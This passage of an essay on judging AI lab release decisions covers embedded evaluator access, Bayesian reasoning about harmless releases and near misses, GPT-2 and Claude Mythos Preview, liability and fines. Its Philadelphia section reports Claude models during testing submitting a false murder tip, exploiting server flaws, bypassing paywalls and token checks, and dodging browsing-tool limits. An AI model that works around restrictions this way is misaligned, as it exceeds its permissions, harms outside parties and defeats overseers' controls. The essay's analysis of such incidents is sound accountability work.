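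Assessors' findings depend on what the company lets them see. For its review of a different part of the August report, published on 20 October, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the assessment of acceleration, METR had 11 weeks and far more data, but it had to ask for each item. Park notes in a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help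 other developers go faster. That may be true, but without them readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, under which a METR team gets access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Sizov's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This right is valuable to a judge because it makes it harder to hide a bad decision by claiming trade secrecy.

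OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet the promise.

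Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Such a review might have exposed the missing sycophancy test in April 2025. But neither announced project covers how OpenAI's leaders weigh the results when they decide whether to launch, so anyone judging the next release would still need the company's own records for that.

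## What a good outcome shows about a risky decision

A year after its release, lab A's model has caused no harm. The head of lab A asks the board for permission to release the next model after the same amount of testing, arguing that everything went well last time. The board kept few records of the first decision and brought in no outside assessors, so the good result is most of the evidence it has. That result should lower the board's estimate of the risk only slightly.

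### One harmless release and ten

Suppose the board thinks the chance of disaster per release is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. If it is 2%, a release has a 98% chance of doing no harm, and if it is 20%, an 80% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher figure after one harmless release is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 45%

Before the release, the board put the chance that the decision carried the higher of the two possible risks at 50%. A disaster would have raised that estimate to 91%, because disasters are ten times as common at the higher risk. One bad result would therefore change the board's estimate much more than one good result.

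| Harmless releases in a row | Probability that the risk is 20% | Average chance of disaster at the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The last column can never fall below 2%, the lowest risk the board considered. In the original example, releasing now at a 2% risk was 14 units worse than waiting, so a long run of good results could convince the board that the lab belongs in the safer group without making its next release better than waiting.

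For that, the risk would have to be below about 0.44%, and harmless releases are poor evidence about risks so small. If the board were trying to tell whether the risk was 0.2% or 2%, ten harmless releases would lower the probability of the higher figure only to 45%, and lowering it to 12% would take about 110. A good record can rule out a very high risk fairly quickly. But when a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the board needs to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one, and no lab has released enough models to make that possible.

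### When ten releases count as fewer

The 12% figure assumes the ten releases were independent. If they all relied on the same safety filter, which either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the ten results count as one, and the probability of the higher risk is still 45%. If the lab built the ten models from two base models, and models with the same base all succeed or all fail, the results count as two and the probability is 40%.

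The releases must also be comparable. If seven of the ten models were too weak to cause a disaster even if flawed, only the other three give the board any evidence, and the probability is 35%. This is a common problem with AI because labs keep releasing stronger models. For example, releasing ten chatbots without harm provides little evidence about the safety of a model that can break into computer networks.

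Harm can also take time to appear. If half of all disasters became apparent more than a year after the release, one year without a visible disaster would lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to 48%. The board should also check who chose the ten launches. A lab head who counts ten quiet launches may have left out an eleventh that the lab withdrew after three days.

### Near misses

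A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck caused little or none. Suppose there are two near misses for every disaster, and each reveals a flaw without hurting anyone. At the lower risk, 2% of releases end in disaster, 4% in a near miss and 94% without incident. At the higher risk, 20% end in disaster, 40% in a near miss and 40% without incident.

After a release without incident, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 30%. After a near miss it rises to 91%, as it would after a disaster, because near misses are also ten times as common at the higher risk. A board that records both results as "no harm" will estimate 45% either way, which is too high after a release without incident and far too low after a near miss.

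Experiments suggest that people confuse a good outcome with a good decision. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. This is a form of outcome bias, and it may lead an organisation to reward a manager for an event that should have worried it.

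In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley looked at how near misses affect people's later decisions. In one experiment, everyone received data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate, and explain that people feel safer after a near miss because they count it as a success.

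Surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, so it would be fair to defend these participants as reasoning like the board if they had learned only that nothing bad happened. But a near miss also shows that the danger was present, and if people already have good data on how often failures occur, one lucky escape should hardly change their estimate.

How people think about a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the abstract of a later paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who see near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. Seeing them as disasters that almost happened has the opposite effect. A lab can encourage the second view by requiring every incident report to include what prevented the harm and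 whether the lab had planned it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In a test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as though it might know something about one of the murders. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

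Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this case and others on 9 October without naming the affected organisations. Claude had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

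These statements are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the result and the police were mainly criticising how the company had handled the test. The police also said that their own safeguards had limited the impact. This is the important point for judging Anthropic, because nothing the company did stopped the tip. The lack of harm is evidence that the website's spam filter works, but it provides almost no information about Anthropic's controls. In Anthropic's defence, a tip that got past the filter would still have gone to the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting, so detectives might not have acted on it. But the same test could have reached a website with no filter and no one to vet tips.

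Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and took another nine days to tell the police. Nine days is not very long for a company that is also working out what else its models have done. The 72 days are harder to excuse because they suggest that nobody was routinely checking what the model submitted to real websites.

How far to blame Anthropic depends on what it knew and when. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic knew by 30 July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The decision to run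 the July test came before both disclosures, so they can't count against it. They do count against leaving other tests with internet access unexamined until late September, although the disclosed incidents involved stronger models and a different kind of test.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. If that is right, the cases share a cause, and several minor incidents show that the tendency is widespread. They don't show that the next incident will be minor too, because the harm may depend on which website the model happens to be using.

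Anthropic deserves credit for its response. The police did not know about the tip until the company told them, so its public record would look better if it had searched less thoroughly or kept quiet. It also turned off internet access for all its internal testing until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. That is how an organisation acts when it regards an event as a near-disaster. A judge comparing two labs should therefore find out how hard each looked for incidents before counting how many it reported.

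### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

A good outcome can also count against a cautious leader. If a lab holds back a model and nothing terrible happens, critics may conclude that the model was never dangerous.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss the dangers.

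OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had not found any extremists doing so.

Some critics dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. Others had more specific objections, several of which appear in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate whose recreation of GPT-2 had helped show how weak the barrier was, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they produce. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very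 useful in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare.

OpenAI also had defenders. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment that had got researchers to debate how to publish risky work. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

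Cohen's and Huyen's objections are better than the charge that nothing happened, because both rest on facts available in 2019. If anyone competent could rebuild the model within months, withholding it reduced the risk only slightly. If withholding it also delayed work on detection, it did more harm than it appeared to. But the delay lasted only nine months, and OpenAI used that time to study the risks with outside partners, giving them access to larger versions of the model than the public had. Given the evidence in February 2019, the delay was a defensible precaution against a vaguely described danger, though OpenAI could have taken it with less drama.

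The absence of visible misuse is weaker evidence than either side might wish. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. The people it found discussing misuse understood little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers concluded that unskilled and moderately skilled users were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, but warned that skilled criminals and governments might be using such models without leaving any visible sign.

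Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group is trying to misuse the model. If it is an amateur group that would leave public traces 80% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to 17%. If it is an intelligence agency that would leave traces 5% of the time, finding none lowers it only to 49%. OpenAI's monitoring was therefore good evidence about whether amateurs were trying to misuse the model, but almost no evidence about whether states were.

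OpenAI based the November release only partly on this silence. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had also written in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the model released that month could stop the full release. The staged release is easier to defend than an unconditional refusal because outsiders could see what evidence the company was waiting for.

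### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic kept a much more capable model from the public. Three of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had since co-founded the company, so one could reasonably ask whether they were exaggerating again.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The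 model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It aimed to eventually release models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

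The wider release came nine weeks later, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on 9 June, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts some safeguards for trusted partners. In October, Anthropic added three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

Someone who thinks the April warning was hype can point to GPT-2. Its developer said the model was too dangerous to release, then released it, and the predicted flood of fake news did not follow. Anthropic also stood to gain from alarming people, since a model too powerful for the public sounds like a good product, and the company planned to charge its partners for access once their free credits ran out.

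The commercial motive is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but the precedent is weak. Suppose a sceptic gives even odds to two theories about such warnings. One is that the warnings are pure hype and the models never do serious harm. The other is that the warnings are sincere and one in ten of the models would do serious harm if released. A single harmless release lowers the probability of the second theory from 50% to 47%. OpenAI's warning was also tentative, so a harmless release did not refute it.

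The evidence differed too. In 2019, OpenAI had impressive samples of text and a list of ways people might abuse them, while in 2026 Anthropic had specific flaws in specific programs, including the three described here, which the programs' maintainers had already patched. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw, so that outsiders can later confirm that it has not changed those details since April. Anyone judging the decision needs this kind of dated record, and it would be unwise for a company that had invented its results to create one.

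A critic can accept all this and still think that Anthropic withheld the model from the wrong people. Cohen's argument about GPT-2 applies more strongly here, because a model that finds software flaws can also help fix them, and a small software company outside the partnership could not use it. Project Glasswing partly addressed this problem by giving priority to defenders of the most widely used software. In judging the April decision, it is more useful to ask whether the project left out too many others than whether GPT-2 was harmless.

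### Precautions that look needless

Criminals did not have Mythos Preview between April and June, so they could not have carried out a wave of attacks with it. The table shows why the absence of such attacks reveals little.

| | The company releases the model | The company withholds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release would cause serious harm | Serious harm | Nothing happens |
| Release would be harmless | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

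The two rows look different only in the left-hand column. Suppose there was an even chance that a public release in April would have led to serious attacks, and that a model that dangerous had a 1% chance of leaking from one of the partners and leading to such attacks anyway. After a spring without serious attacks, the probability that a public release would have led to them falls from 50% to 49.7%.

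A year without serious harm after June would not settle whether Mythos Preview could have been released safely in April. Fable 5 had safeguards, and it came out after the partners had spent two months repairing their software. Mythos Preview would have had neither advantage in April. The same problem applies to a lesser degree to GPT-2, whose full version came out after nine months of warnings and research on detection.

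A successful precaution can remove the evidence that it was necessary. OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed the 27-year-old flaw, so no attack on an up-to-date machine will ever show how much damage the flaw could have done. People who later notice that nobody exploited it may conclude that it was never a danger. A judge can instead estimate what the precaution achieved by considering how likely attackers were to find the flaw. They had apparently missed it for 27 years, so the danger without the model was small, but anyone with access to the model might have found it within weeks.

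The absence of a disaster doesn't vindicate Anthropic either. A leader who withholds every model could claim each time to have prevented a disaster, and nobody could prove otherwise. So a judge should ask cautious leaders for the same things as bold ones, including the specific harm they feared, the evidence for it at the time, and what would change their minds. Anthropic did fairly well on this test. In April it named the danger, gave examples, and tied a wider release to better safeguards. The June release therefore fits its announced plan and is not an admission that the danger was imaginary. But the judge would still need evidence that the safeguards were good enough by June.

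Sometimes another company provides the missing comparison. If a rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards in May, a judge could learn a good deal from the results about what releasing Mythos Preview would have done, though less if the partners had fixed the most important flaws by then. Tests on copies of real networks can also help. Both kinds of evidence give the judge some of the information in the left-hand column of the table, but the harm done in getting it depends on who runs the experiment.

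### Catastrophes that leave no judge

After most disasters, people are left to investigate, so the record eventually includes some risky decisions that turned out badly. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate the decisions that led to it or add them to the record.

Suppose a lab releases ten models in each of 2,000 worlds. In half of the worlds, every release has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and in the other half, a 20% chance. On average, people survive in about 817 of the safer worlds and 107 of the more dangerous ones, and everyone dies in the other 1,076. In all 924 surviving worlds, historians look back on ten releases that did no harm.

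The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad suggests that survivors can learn from this record, although they could not have observed any other. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. Similarly, survivors who began with even odds are right to lower the probability of the higher risk to about 12%, since 107 is about 12% of 924.

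But survivors can't check that figure against experience, as a regulator can after a few ordinary disasters. They will never see a release that killed everyone, however many releases they live through. The earlier doubts about whether the releases were independent and comparable also still apply. This makes near misses and smaller disasters especially valuable, because they are the only events in which survivors can observe the danger.

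Blaming leaders after the fact fails completely here, because nobody is left to blame the lab's head in 1,076 of the worlds, and the other 924 have no catastrophe to blame anyone for. If leaders expect criticism only after a disaster, fear of criticism gives them no reason to prefer a 2% risk of killing everyone to a 20% one. Others can hold them to account only for the risk itself, either before the release or in a world that survived it. In each of the 107 dangerous worlds that survived, the head of the lab can truthfully tell the board that all ten releases went well.

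## Deciding who pays, who resigns and who is fined

Suppose a judge has found that the leaders of A and B took the same unjustified risk, and that only B's release hurt anybody. B's victims want an apology and money, a regulator is considering fines, each board has to decide whether to keep its leader, and customers are wondering whether to trust the next model. The disaster matters much more to some of these issues than to others.

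| Response | Question it depends on | Standard that fits best | Does the outcome matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and repair | Whose action caused the harm? | Counterfactual | Yes |
| Compensation | How much worse off did the release leave people? | Counterfactual | Yes |
| Punishment | How wrong was it to take the risk? | Expected effects, then reasoning | Disputed |
| Dismissal | Who should make the next decision? | Reasoning | Only as evidence |
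| Lost trust | How likely is the next release to go wrong? | Reasoning | Only as evidence |

### Answering to the victims

The head of B owes the victims an explanation even if the release was a justified risk. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, calls this duty strict moral answerability. People have it if they caused a harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions, so the child's parents can ask him to explain what happened and what care he took. A short answer may be enough, but he must not tell them that the accident has nothing to do with him.

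Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent fails to take the children to the beach, even for a good reason, the original reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver's precautions failed to keep pedestrians safe. The next best thing is to answer to the family, because walking away would add disrespect to the harm.

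David Shoemaker would deny that the driver is answerable for the accident, since the driver could not have foreseen it and has no reason to drive differently in future. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity to respond to the danger, when he took precautions against accidents in general. The same is true of a lab that tested its model for dangerous flaws and missed one, but not of the unlucky breather imagined by Trusilo and Danks, who had no duty to guard against killing people by breathing.

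Among the forms an answer can take, Baum and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, from an excuse, which admits a fault but shows that blame would be unfair. The head of B can justify the release by showing that it was the better bet. The head may have an excuse if an outside tester reported the wrong figure and a second team missed the error. A head who can offer neither is open to blame.

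Often many people owe an answer. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol's software mistook a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions and sped the car up, and the tyres that Dan had bought to save fuel had little grip on the wet road. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to give one. B's victims could also question the engineers, the testers and any customer who switched off a filter. They might get a dozen partial accounts, so the head of B should answer first, since only the head can order the staff to disclose the rest.

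An apology costs a company little, so it may offer one instead of money. Also, under this account, nobody has a claim against the head of A, who caused no harm, whereas Zimmerman would say that A wronged the people it endangered.

### Paying for the harm

Compensation depends on the outcome because its purpose is to make up for a loss. The law of negligence makes careless people pay only if they harm somebody, so A owes nothing. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pointed out that the same moment of inattention at the wheel can cost one driver millions and another nothing. As Nelkin notes, this conflicts with the Control Principle if what people owe is supposed to match how much they are to blame.

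Compensation doesn't have to match blame. Someone must bear the loss, and it is fairer for a careless driver to bear it than the person they injured. Insurance can also remove much of the luck. If two people, A and B, each have a 2% chance of owing 1,000 units, a fair premium is 20 units each. If only B causes harm, both still pay the same premium, and B's victims receive full compensation.

Under strict liability, B would have to pay even if its head had taken every reasonable precaution. American law applies strict liability to uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when people are careful. Weil, a law professor, gives the examples of rubble from someone's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and thinks the law should treat frontier AI development the same way. A court would then not need to apply the Hand formula to a lab's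 testing, a calculation that hindsight could easily distort.

Tony Honoré, another legal philosopher, defended strict liability in 1988 with an idea he called outcome responsibility. He compared acting to placing a bet. People get the credit and the benefits when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so they should also bear the losses when things go badly. Honoré thought this was fair only if the rules were impartial, applied to everyone in turn, and let people with ordinary abilities expect to win more often than they lost. Outcome responsibility doesn't imply blame, and he thought the law needed a further reason, such as an unusually dangerous activity, before making someone who wasn't at fault pay.

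The argument partly fits AI labs, since a company that would have kept the profits from a sound model can hardly blame a flawed one on fate. But Honoré's condition about winning is harder to meet. At a 0.2% risk, a lab that pays for all the harm it causes still gains an average of 8 units per release, but a single disaster could bankrupt it before those gains add up. Strict liability therefore needs insurance, both to be fair to the lab and to ensure that victims are paid.

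### When the firm cannot pay

Liability also influences what the next lab does. Suppose a lab receives all the benefit of its releases and must pay for all the harm. Releasing now is then worth −10 to the lab and waiting is worth 4, so it waits. But suppose it can pay only 100 units. A disaster costs the lab 100 and leaves the victims to bear the other 900. From the lab's point of view, the values are now

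releasing now: 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8

waiting: 6 − 0.002 × 100 = 5.8

and it releases.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care or buy insurance, and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. In the example, strict liability makes the lab wait only if it can pay more than about 222 units. A negligence rule does slightly better, because a lab that takes due care pays nothing. If waiting counts as due care, the lab will wait if it can pay more than 200 units.

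The law could require the lab to insure against the full 1,000 units. If the insurer charged 20 units for an immediate release and 2 for a tested one, the lab would again compare −10 for releasing now with 4 for testing first. If the insurer charged the same for both, the lab would release now. Insurers would therefore have to assess each lab's testing, and there are some risks they could not insure at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes literally existential risks as obviously uninsurable by commercial companies.

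In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that came close to an uninsurable disaster. In the magazine Noema, he describes an AI system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. The company can still pay for the smaller harm, so the prospect of punitive damages gives it a reason to be careful.

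Suppose releasing now also carries a 4% chance of a smaller incident, which does 5 units of harm and reveals the same kind of flaw, and that waiting cuts that chance to 0.4%. Compensation of 5 units would hardly affect the lab's choice. But if a court would award more than about 61 units in total for such an incident, a lab that can pay only 100 units is better off waiting.

Making the lab bear all of the expected loss it now escapes would take much more. That loss is 0.02 × 900 = 18 units, so the lab would have to pay an extra 450 units per incident, which it cannot afford. If incidents were five times as common, an extra 90 units each would be enough. The proposal therefore works best when small failures are much more frequent than disasters.

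*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. (The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they would be about 11 times.) Smaller harms that go together with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and the damages would give companies only a noisy signal about what to change. The paper argues that if someone could price the risks accurately, the government would do better to insure them and charge each company according to its risk.

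Companies might also prevent the small incidents without making a disaster less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and replies that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is the right test, but a jury would find the reduction very hard to estimate. Heavy damages could also discourage a lab from looking for incidents or reporting them. Anthropic's false murder tip came to light only because the company searched for such cases, so courts should reduce the damages against a lab that reports its own incidents.

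### Punishing the result or the risk

Most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder. H. L. A. Hart, whom Nelkin quotes, asked why someone who fails by accident should get a lighter sentence when they may be equally dangerous and wicked. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of 1962, largely removes the difference in punishment between attempted and completed crimes, but keeps it for the gravest crimes. Hawaii adopted a similar rule in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972), which puts an attempt in the same class as the crime attempted. The commentary gives murder as the only exception for sentencing.

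The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), looks for a reason to punish successful attempts more harshly than failed ones. Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice, but Dee kills and Dum misses. Deterrence doesn't explain why Dee should suffer more, because nobody who shoots makes a further choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence of a more determined attempt, but the evidence is poor and incomplete. Punishing people on that basis would be like sentencing them by age, which would be unjust even if older criminals turned out to be more determined on average.

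Lewis then suggests that the practice is a lottery in disguise. He imagines courts making everyone guilty of attempted murder, successful or not, draw straws, with the same chance of death that they had imposed on their victim. The losers would die and the winners would serve a short prison term. Lewis then changes the lottery in small steps. An official draws the straws before the trial, then replaces them with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and finally uses the crime itself as the draw, so that the criminal loses if the victim died. Lewis finds no step that makes the procedure less just, and the last version is what courts already do.

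It also has a practical advantage, because the criminal automatically faces the same risk as the victim and nobody has to measure it. That would be useful with AI, where one expert may put a risk at 0.2% and an equally reliable expert may put it at 20%.

The main objection to the lottery is that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, yet some of them die and others go free. The court can't blame luck, because it chose to leave their fate to luck. A defender of the lottery can reply that people accept lotteries as equal treatment when they have to allocate a burden that is hard to divide. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument, but suspects that the objector is right and admits that he doesn't understand why. One reason the objector may be right is that courts can divide most punishments quite easily. A court that could fine A and B the same amount doesn't need to draw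 lots between them.

The usual treatment of lab heads falls short even of Lewis's lottery. In that lottery, the court first convicts everyone who took the wrongful risk, and the winners still serve a sentence. By contrast, the head of A will probably not even face an investigation.

British health and safety law comes closer to equal treatment. According to Hansard (1989), the Science Museum in London faced charges after inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in its water cooling plant, although nobody had caught the disease. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction, holding that a "risk" to the public meant a possibility of danger. 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of barristers' chambers, describes Legionnaires' outbreaks at the manufacturer Faltec in which five people fell ill and doctors put one into an induced coma. In both cases, the offence was exposing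 people to the risk.

An injury makes the offence easier to prove. In *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), a nine-year-old boy reached through a gap beside some electric gates and pressed the exit button, and the gates opened and crushed him. The Court of Appeal let the prosecution of the firm that had fitted the electronic parts continue. It held that prosecutors need not prove that the firm caused his death, only that it exposed people to a more than trivial risk. The death was itself enough evidence of a risk for the firm to have a case to answer. Without an injury, prosecutors have to identify the danger in some other way. Using an injury as evidence of risk is legitimate, provided the court doesn't then treat the risk as larger or more obvious than it was.

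Actual harm can also increase the fine. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales, a court starts with the seriousness and likelihood of the harm risked. It must then consider an increase if the offence was a significant cause of actual harm. Suppose A and B were large companies that risked the most serious kind of harm, and the court rated its likelihood as low and their culpability as high. Both fines would start at £540,000. If the court moved B up one category because of the disaster, B's fine would start at £1.1 million. However, the court must also consider an increase when an offence exposed many people to the risk. Both labs exposed many people, so the court could move both up and fine them equally.

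Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models before any harm occurs if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, for instance by refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, so a disaster might still increase the fine.

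These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Incidents at AI labs prompted what Euronews called the first test of them (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission could open investigations that month over AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The law doesn't require the regulator to wait for an incident, but if it investigates only after one, it will still treat A and B differently.

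Fines for taking the risk also help deter firms that cannot pay for a disaster. The lab that can pay only 100 units gains 2.2 by releasing early, so it would wait if it were sure to be fined 3 units for skipping the tests. That fine would be 3% of turnover if the lab's annual turnover were also 100 units. But if the regulator caught only half of such releases, the expected fine would be 1.5 units and the lab would release early. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The example suggests that deterring a poorly funded lab takes both liability and fines, since the lab pays damages only after harm occurs and is fined only if inspectors notice the risk.

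### Keeping the job and keeping trust

A board deciding who will make the next decision should use the reasoning standard. The heads of A and B reasoned alike, so if the two boards apply the standard consistently, they will dismiss both or neither. The boards don't need to wait for proof of gross negligence, because the business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits but doesn't give anyone a right to stay in charge.

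*The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) gives a reason for letting results count. People who take risks on behalf of others can hide rare dangers behind a long run of good years, even from an inspector. Taleb and Sandis therefore argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should bear some of the damage. Under Hammurabi's code, for example, a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis add that losses also remove bad risk-takers. Crashes eventually take bad drivers off the road, even if nobody could have measured how dangerous they were.

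Dismissing every lab head who has a disaster would filter out careless heads, but only after enormous harm. Take the careful and careless labs from before, with a 2% and an 8% chance of disaster per release. After ten releases, boards would have dismissed 57% of the careless heads and 18% of the careful ones, each after a disaster. Dismissing heads for bad reasoning does far less harm, though they might conceal it, which is a good reason to let outsiders inspect the records.

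Leaders sometimes resign without having been at fault. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later concluded that it could not blame the government for Argentina's decision. The head of B could resign to acknowledge what happened, or because the victims would not accept help from the company while the same person ran it. But a resignation can satisfy the public before anyone has found the cause, and it removes someone who may know a lot about it. Anyone judging the two leaders shouldn't treat the resignation of B's head as proof of fault, or the fact that A's head kept the job as proof of innocence.

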